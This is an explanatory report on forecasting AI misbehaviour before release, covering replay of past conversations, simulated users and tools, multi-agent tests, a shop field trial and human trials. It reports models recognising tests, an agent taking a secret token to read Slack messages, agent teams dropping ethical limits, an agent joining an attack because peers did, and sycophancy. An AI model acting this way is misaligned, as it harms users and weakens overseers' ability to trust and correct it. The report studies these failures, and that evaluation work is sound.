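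OpenAI discovered the habit only after releasing GPT-5.1. When the researchers later used that model to replay older conversations, their automated auditor found it. The habit first appeared with GPT-5.1, so the earlier model's replies would not have shown it. This result is encouraging, but it is only one example, and it involves a fairly common behaviour.

For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The forecast implied that the behavior had nearly disappeared since GPT-5.2, but its rate had more than tripled.

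The researchers traced errors like this by running one more replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. They could then split each error into two factors:

> observed / forecast = (observed / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / forecast)

In the first factor, both sides use the same model and type of conversation, so any difference comes from the replay environment. In the second, only the conversations differ, because the forecast used conversations with GPT-5.2. The changed conversations alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from the real product's, a problem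 they say they have since fixed.

Engineering faults are easier to fix than unpredictable public behavior. A developer can look for them before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and checking whether this reproduces the known rates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, and its system card for GPT-5.6 reports a median error of 1.5, with several errors too large to be due to chance. OpenAI also saw no calculator hacking in the replays of GPT-5.6 Sol, but given the GPT-5.4 forecast, that result is reassuring only if the fixes worked.

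OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the replay software too much since making them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had called the method "still experimental". If the software changes with every release, the fifth step never gets done properly.

The city could use replay to reject a clearly worse model, but should be careful about using it to approve a model. To allow for another error as large as a factor of 21, it would need a forecast of about 1 in 210,000 to support its limit of 1 in 10,000, but OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

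### Whether models recognise a replay

Replayed conversations come from real users, so they contain few of the clues that reveal a constructed test. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model whole transcripts and asked whether each was a test. They also used monitors to search the model's chain of thought for metagaming and, separately, for statements that it was in an alignment test.

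| Measure | Real use | Replay | Constructed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it wrongly flagged often came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

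This largely answers the objection that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* made the stronger claim that the model doesn't realise it is being tested. That is a reasonable summary for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats, but it isn't true of more recent models working as agents.

### Replaying agents that use tools

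An agent's next step often depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. The developer can't safely connect the new model to the live systems, because the model might cause the harm that the replay is supposed to predict. If the benefits assistant could update claims, a replay with real access might cancel somebody's payments.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past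 tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart. A bad judge would also score 50 per cent, but the researchers spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge in turn, which makes that explanation less likely.

There is some evidence that these replays predict real behaviour. Replays of GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that it would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of Sol. An action is seriously unwanted if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it.

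OpenAI later replayed 54,218 Codex tasks with both Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its monitor flagged 34 such actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra received fewer flags overall but searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of these replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. The originals came from a mixture of models, so some of the gap between them and Astra's replays may reflect Astra's general tendency to mention tests. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge, which picked the simulated version as real 42.6 per cent of the time. But the judge was Sol, so this result doesn't measure how well Astra could spot a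 simulation. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the improvement, but the comparison can't exclude tasks in which a model was aware of the test and didn't mention it in its written reasoning.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

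Most outside evaluators have no access to a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9 per cent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would do better, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

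Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Ninety-five per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but the real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so an outsider could still tell common problems from rare ones.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a grader can't easily tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing them in the chain of thought.

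Sheahan and Carroll report that predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, than for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of only 3.6 across the eight misalignment categories, which include all six, unless a few enormous errors dominate the 37-fold figure. Either way, short chats from 2023 are a poor basis for predicting how an agent will handle a long task with tools.

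### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 of its prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, which tests models in invented scenarios. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models, with a rank correlation of 0.973, which is about the difference made by moving one model two places.

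This is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour, such as deception and resisting oversight, while many WildChat conversations are trivial. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. The first is that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, which would give outsiders an easy way to compare models on serious risks. The second is that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. In that case, a good Petri ranking is weaker evidence about serious misbehaviour than it seems.

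Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. The second assumes less about what WildChat can reveal, and it is hard to see how a greeting could reveal a willingness to resist oversight. Both methods also tended to give newer models better scores, and any two measures whose scores improve over time will rank models similarly. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model as well.

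### What a replay misses

A replay stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. If the new model is warmer than the old one, a resident in debt may confide in it more and come back every night. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but a simulated user may not change her habits as a real one would. Their forecast for emotional reliance was only a third of the real rate, though the replay environment may have caused the underestimate. A replay also keeps the old model's earlier replies, so it misses errors the new model would have made in them. For example, a replay of the tenth reply starts from the old model's correct household size, even if the new model would have got it wrong in the third.

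The method also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. For example, a new model that can fill in appeal forms will attract claims companies whose agents never used the old one, so no old conversation contains their requests. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available, which helps with gradual changes in use but not with a new kind of use.

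The study also left out some existing uses. Its ChatGPT forecasts excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, users who didn't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and all traffic from software that other organisations build on OpenAI's models. The city's assistant would fall into the last group, and residents would often attach files such as payslips and letters.

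A sample of ordinary conversations this size is also too small to measure very rare harms. Williams and colleagues propose replaying more of the risky conversations and then weighting the results by how common such conversations are. For example, the city could replay 10,000 conversations about irregular income and multiply their failure rate by 0.01 if they make up 1 per cent of use. This would help only if somebody already knew which kinds of conversation were risky.

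Finally, OpenAI chose the conversations, wrote the categories, ran the graders and reported the results. Outsiders can read its registered forecasts but can't recount the flagged replies. Using the same graders before and after release also hides the graders' mistakes. If 40 in every 100,000 replies are deceptive and the grader catches half of them both times, the forecast and the observed rate will both be 20 per 100,000. The forecast will look perfect although the true rate is twice as high. To find the missed cases, someone has to read replies that the grader passed. Only about 1 in 5,000 of these would be deceptive, so a reader would need to check about 15,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The city is better placed than most outsiders to do this because it holds its residents' conversations and can have its caseworkers check the grader before it trusts a forecast.

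## Simulated users, markets and organisations

Replays test only single replies, so developers test whole conversations before release by having a second language model play the user. Researchers also let several agents trade or work together, or leave one agent to run a business for weeks. These tests have shown that an agent that usually succeeds at a task often fails at least once over repeated attempts, and that agents working as a team can break rules that the same model follows when working alone. The tests are less useful for predicting how often an agent will fail with the public, because simulated users are more cooperative than real ones.

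### A test with a simulated customer

*τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used test of customer service agents, with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent never sees. The agent must follow a policy and has tools for reading and changing a database. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its use of the tools.

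Suppose the city built a test like this for a version of its benefits assistant that can update claims. The simulated customer's instructions might read: "You are Maria. You started a job on 3 March and want your housing benefit recalculated. Give the date only if asked." The test would then run as a loop:

1. The database starts in a known state, with Maria's income recorded as zero.
2. The simulated Maria writes a message.
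3. The assistant either replies or uses a tool. If it uses a tool, the database may change, and the assistant sees the result and chooses again. If it replies, the loop returns to step 2.
4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced. It also searches the replies for facts Maria needed, such as her new payment.

The score is a product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

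> score = (database is correct) × (required information was given)

*τ-bench* gives each simulated customer instructions for which the policy allows only one correct outcome. Scoring therefore takes little computation and needs no judge. But the paper warns that an agent can pass and still break the policy, for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it. The benefits assistant could ask Maria for her immigration status, which the city's rules forbid, and still get full marks, because the question doesn't change the database.

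A successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), gives the simulated customer tools as well, so the agent may have to talk the customer through steps that only the customer can take. The city would need a simulated user with tools to test whether the assistant can guide a resident through uploading a payslip.

### Succeeding every time

Researchers use pass^k to measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. If an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that the agent succeeds at least once in k runs. The same agent's pass@8 is above 99.99 per cent, so a developer that reports only pass@k can hide how inconsistent an agent is.

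For a whole set of tasks, pass^k is an average:

> pass^k = average over tasks of pᵏ

Here p is the agent's success rate on one task. Two agents with the same overall accuracy of 90 per cent can have very different pass^8 scores, depending on how their failures are spread across tasks. An agent that fails one run in ten on every task has a pass^8 of 43 per cent, while one that always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always completes the rest has a pass^8 of 90 per cent. The city would much prefer the second, because it could find out which tasks that agent fails and give them to caseworkers.

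Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in four out of five runs, there are ten possible sets of three runs. Four of those ten sets contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 0.4.

### What the Princeton measurements found

Rabanser and colleagues, who divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, defined twelve measurements of these properties. They used them to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on *τ-bench* and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require skills such as web browsing and file handling. An earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, so they used only the other 26.

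The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. They then reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and changed details such as field names and date formats. The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under each disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

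Most models coped well with broken tools, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. This is worrying for a public service, because residents will phrase the same question in many ways. Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in different orders, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

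The agents' reported confidence was of limited use for identifying the tasks they had failed. Recent models are better calibrated, which means that when they report 80 per cent confidence, they succeed about 80 per cent of the time. But an agent that reported 80 per cent on every task could be perfectly calibrated without indicating which tasks it had failed. The city would need the assistant to distinguish likely successes from likely failures so that it could pass the doubtful cases to a caseworker. On GAIA, models have not noticeably improved at making this distinction, and some of the newest have got worse.

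Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* updates the results with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All the new models were noticeably more accurate, but on GAIA these two were no more reliable than their predecessors. The update also corrects the formula for outcome consistency, which had made agents look more erratic than they were. The original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five scored the same as one that succeeded in two. Under the corrected formula, the first scores 0.36 and the second 0.04.

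An agent can still score well on outcome consistency by failing consistently. The least accurate of the 15 agents completed 16.7 per cent of its tasks, but its outcome consistency was 0.80, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85.

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5 per cent and an outcome consistency of 0.83 on the 26 airline tasks. With five runs per task, that consistency score implies that GPT-5.5 succeeded on some runs and failed on others for 18 to 27 per cent of the tasks. When a successful run was compared with a failed one, GPT-5.5 had been more confident in the successful run 72 per cent of the time; chance would give 50 per cent. A judge model found rule violations in about 6 per cent of cases.

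None of these numbers would transfer to another job. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency score of 0.84 on *τ-bench* but 0.61 on GAIA. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of easy and hard tasks, and the judge. The tests are also small. Even if an agent completed all 26 airline tasks on every run, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 9, if we treat each task as one independent trial.

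Media reports can omit these qualifications. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* gives scores of 62.9 to 70.2 per cent on *τ-bench* for models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but those scores come from tests with simulated customers, not from production.

### Whether simulated users behave like people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic simulated customers are by replacing the simulated customer in *τ-bench* with 451 people recruited online. The people played the customer in all 165 tasks with the same agent. The researchers then compared them with 31 language models in the same role.

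The models simulating customers were too cooperative. They tended to supply all the details at once and rarely seemed unsure of what they wanted. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people were more likely to push back. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. The simulated customers also overrated the service, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18 per cent of the scale.

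For each habit, Zhou and colleagues compared how often models and people showed it:

> similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of the two rates)

If simulated customers thanked the agent in 60 per cent of their messages and people did so in 20 per cent of theirs, the similarity score would be 50 (100 × 2 × 20/80). The researchers combined such scores with measures of task success and customer ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Outside OpenAI's GPT models, more capable models weren't reliably better at playing the customer.

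Simulators did better at reproducing the agent's success rate. With tasks grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between two groups of people. A simulator can therefore sound unlike a person and still give roughly the right success rate. However, other simulators were off by up to 22 points, and a developer can't tell which simulators are accurate without testing them against people.

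*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the same agent's success rate can change with the model that simulates the customer. A GPT-4o agent succeeded in 67.0 per cent of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so a developer could raise the agent's score by about nine points just by changing the simulator.

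They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of the agent's success with simulated customers, from 0 to 100 per cent, so that its simulated average would be 50 per cent. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, which is fairly close, but its success rate varied by dialect. It was 50.6 per cent with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A city that tested its assistant only with simulated residents could miss a gap like this.

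The gap between simulated and human customers also varied with task difficulty. The agent failed the hardest tasks in all five simulated runs, but succeeded in 30.8 per cent of attempts with Americans. Some of that difference is probably chance, because an agent that succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time has about a 17 per cent chance of failing five runs in a row. Chance is a worse explanation for the drop on moderately difficult tasks, from 60 per cent with simulated customers to 39 per cent with people. Repeating the simulation would probably have raised the 60 per cent towards the agent's average of about 68 per cent over all the shop tasks.

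The people in both studies were also following instructions. They had no real refund at stake and may have been more patient than a resident whose rent is due. The gap between simulation and actual use could therefore be wider than the gap measured in either study.

Researchers are trying to build less agreeable simulators. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls the excessive agreeableness "benevolence bias" and cites simulators that insist, manipulate emotionally or act with malicious intent. *T1-Bench* (2026) instead tunes its simulated customers to finish tasks efficiently and keeps them from making requests that the agent's tools can't handle. This makes scoring cleaner but excludes some of the conversations the city should worry about most, since an assistant without the right tool may invent an answer.

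### When every agent serves its own client

Even a perfect simulated resident would test only one conversation at a time, but some harms come from many conversations together. Suppose that each month the benefits office refuses 10,000 claims and can decide 3,000 appeals. An appeal used to take an afternoon to write, so only 1,500 people a month appealed, mostly those with a strong case. Now every refused resident has an agent with the instruction "get me whatever I'm legally entitled to".

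Appealing takes an agent almost no effort and even a weak appeal sometimes succeeds, so every agent appeals. The office receives 10,000 appeals a month, and its backlog grows by 7,000 a month. After three months, 21,000 people are waiting, and a new appeal will take seven months. A resident who was wrongly refused used to get her money within the month, but now she may lose her home before the money arrives.

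No agent lied, broke a law or disobeyed its client, and testing any one of them against an empty appeals office would reveal no problem. Aligning each agent doesn't align the group, because each agent's target covers only its own client and no agent's target includes the queue, where the harm occurs. An agent that held back would give up its client's chance of success and shorten the queue by only about 15 minutes.

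It would be easier for the city to change the appeals process than to rely on agents to consider the people behind them in the queue. There is some reason to expect an aligned agent to consider them, because 15 minutes for each of 10,000 people adds up to about 100 days of waiting. But the agent would have to know how long the queue was, and then act against its client's lawful interests on behalf of strangers. Many clients would switch to an agent that didn't. The city could instead, for example, have caseworkers sort appeals on arrival and decide the strongest first. It could test such a change with simulated agents, provided that the simulation included the queue.

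Großmann reviews other ways that groups of agents can go wrong. De Marzo and colleagues studied opinion and found that agents that conformed to one another could end up, as a group, holding the opposite of their default position. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal, but private messages sometimes led them to pursue conflicting ones. Bajaj and colleagues changed a group's decision by changing only the order in which the agents spoke. As Großmann acknowledges, none of the studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Conformity also seems to have played a part in a real incident, the attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, noting "peers doing it".

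Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market for studying agents with different clients. In the experiments, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 sold for businesses such as restaurants. Each customer wanted particular items and features, so the researchers could calculate how good each purchase was. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible purchases. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

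Individual customers might barely notice this habit, but it changes what businesses compete on. If residents' agents chose claims companies in the same way, companies would have reason to invest in answering quickly but little reason to improve their advice. The market was artificial and the models date from 2025, so the effect may differ in size for current agents. Microsoft published the software, so others can repeat the test.

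### When agents work for the same client

A group of agents can behave worse than its members even when they don't serve conflicting clients. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents built on the same model and working towards the same goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models.

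Ten of the 12 tasks asked for a business proposal. The researchers based them on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide had once pursued through discriminatory loans. The team's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another before one of them wrote the proposal. A grader model scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Anthropic's published principles.

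In the other two tasks, the agents wrote programs. One had to recommend news articles, and false articles attracted more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them. The researchers could score these tasks without a grader model by running each program and counting the false articles it recommended or the sepsis cases it missed.

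With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap on the proposals. To check the grader, the researchers had people rate 74 proposals without knowing which came from a team. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ethics ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the grader. The human and grader scores agreed only moderately on individual proposals, but both showed a large gap between single agents and teams.

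The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers divided the work into narrow pieces and often left the ethical limits out of the instructions for each piece. An agent working out financial projections rarely considered who might get hurt, whereas an agent working alone was given the whole problem. Second, agents that did raise concerns had little influence. Their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had itself written a more balanced method.

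A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on an ethics scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On news recommendations, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team, but teams still behaved worse than single agents by the same margin. A developer that saw only the improvement in single agents would not have known whether this gap had closed.

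OpenAI's models didn't show a similar gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini's teams struggled even to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that the gap exists in some realistic cases. They also chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, so the results don't show how often teams misbehave in ordinary work.

The city could run into the same problem if it split its assistant into one agent that interviews residents, one that looks up the rules and one that writes the reply. It would have to put the ban on asking about immigration status in the interviewer's own instructions and test the three agents together. A fourth agent to review the work might not help, since reviewers in the software teams often approved work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

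### A shop with real customers

Most research on testing agents covers short periods. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on how to validate agents and found only 14 that dealt mainly with whether the evidence stays valid over time. Errors and the effects of customers learning what an agent will agree to can both build up over weeks.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) was a field trial with real customers and money. With Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices, ordered from suppliers and answered customers' messages. The customers were not typical shoppers, as most were Anthropic employees, who enjoyed testing the agent's limits.

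The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Customers talked the agent into giving them discounts and free items. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When someone pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

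Andon Labs had already tested the same model in a simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents run an imaginary vending machine, starting with $500. Claude Sonnet 3.7 roughly tripled its money on average over five runs, although it lost money in the worst one. The comparison with the real shop is loose, because the two businesses differed and the one real month could have been unlucky. A plausible reason for the different results is that the simulation left out customers' pressure for discounts, which caused much of the damage in the real shop. A formula determined how much simulated customers bought at each price, so they could not beg for a lower one.

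In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase of the shop experiment, which used newer Claude models, better tools and stricter procedures. The shop had largely stopped losing money. Anthropic had also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. This agent turned down more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many.

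## Experiments with human users

Because simulated users are too cooperative, an AI system also needs testing with people. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to use the system or do without it, then compare how the two groups fare. Because the groups initially differ only by chance, the comparison isn't biased by differences between people who would choose to use the system and those who wouldn't. Such experiments have found that people can get little help from a model that does very well alone, and that they tend to prefer one that flatters them. Trials are too slow and too small to support the city's whole claim about its benefits assistant, but the city could learn a lot by choosing at random who gets the assistant first.

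A resident's outcome depends on what she asks, believes and does, as well as on the assistant's answer. Suppose 80 per cent of residents mention every detail that matters, the assistant then answers correctly 99 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of the people who get a correct answer act on it properly. The share of residents it helps is:

> 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 0.475

A perfect assistant would raise this only to 0.48. Tests of the assistant's answers measure only the 0.99, not the other two numbers, which have far more room to improve.

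### The Oxford trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) measured this gap with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions behind their choice.

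The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
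|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a model as for people with one, so if a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47 per cent of the others did. The groups were about equally good at choosing a course of action, and were right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 56.3 per cent for the models alone and 20 per cent for guessing.

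The table shows two losses. The first occurred because the models often received incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains without saying where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the patient in the scenario had gallstones. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

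The second loss came after the model mentioned a relevant condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. Participants were therefore only slightly better than the models at separating right suggestions from wrong ones. The scoring probably explains some of this loss, since a shorter list is less likely to contain a correct condition.

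Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testing, did not predict these results. The models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about the same conditions when fewer than 20 per cent of their users succeeded. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

The participants weren't ill, and they received £2.25 each to take part. Someone in real pain would know where it hurt without consulting a script, but might be too frightened to describe it clearly. The trial therefore can't show how large the gap would be for patients.

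### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with current models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relies on the Oxford result.

More medical knowledge alone wouldn't help much, because the models already did well when they had the full scenario, but asking better questions might. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 outpatients in which the doctor could reach the final diagnosis from just the referral letter and the patient's account in 66 cases. Bean told The Star that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. Newer models may already do this more often, but only another trial could show whether their users end up better off.

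The gap also depends on the users. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial that randomly assigned 68 medical students to work with or without a language model. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without it. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of diagnoses, which might explain why the result differed from Oxford's, although the cases and the task were also different. A successful trial with the city's caseworkers therefore wouldn't show that residents could use the assistant equally well.

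### Loneliness and flattery

The Oxford participants had a single task, but some effects of AI systems build up over weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

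The differences between these groups were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people assigned personal topics ended about 0.03 points higher than people who chose their own, and people assigned a voice version ended 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people assigned text. Even these comparisons are less reliable than they look, because the researchers adjusted them for time spent chatting, which the assigned version had affected. Adjusting for something that the random assignment influenced can bring back the bias that the assignment removed.

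The trial's best-known finding is that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers didn't randomise the amount of use. Although they accounted for how lonely people were at the start, someone whose month went badly might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely overall. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is better designed to answer that question because its control group played word games instead.

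Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user, have found larger effects. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In two related experiments with written scenarios, people in the comparison group were told they were in the wrong, so some of the effect there may have come from this criticism rather than from flattery.

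*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a neutral model that neither agreed nor disagreed. In a three-week trial, 1,364 people discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or had no AI model. Satisfaction with real-life social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The models kept no memory between conversations, so the trial provides little evidence about an assistant that remembers a resident from one night to the next.

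In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The city should therefore be wary of judging its assistant by satisfaction scores. Residents would probably give good ratings to an assistant that told them their appeals were strong, until they received the decisions.

### Persuasion

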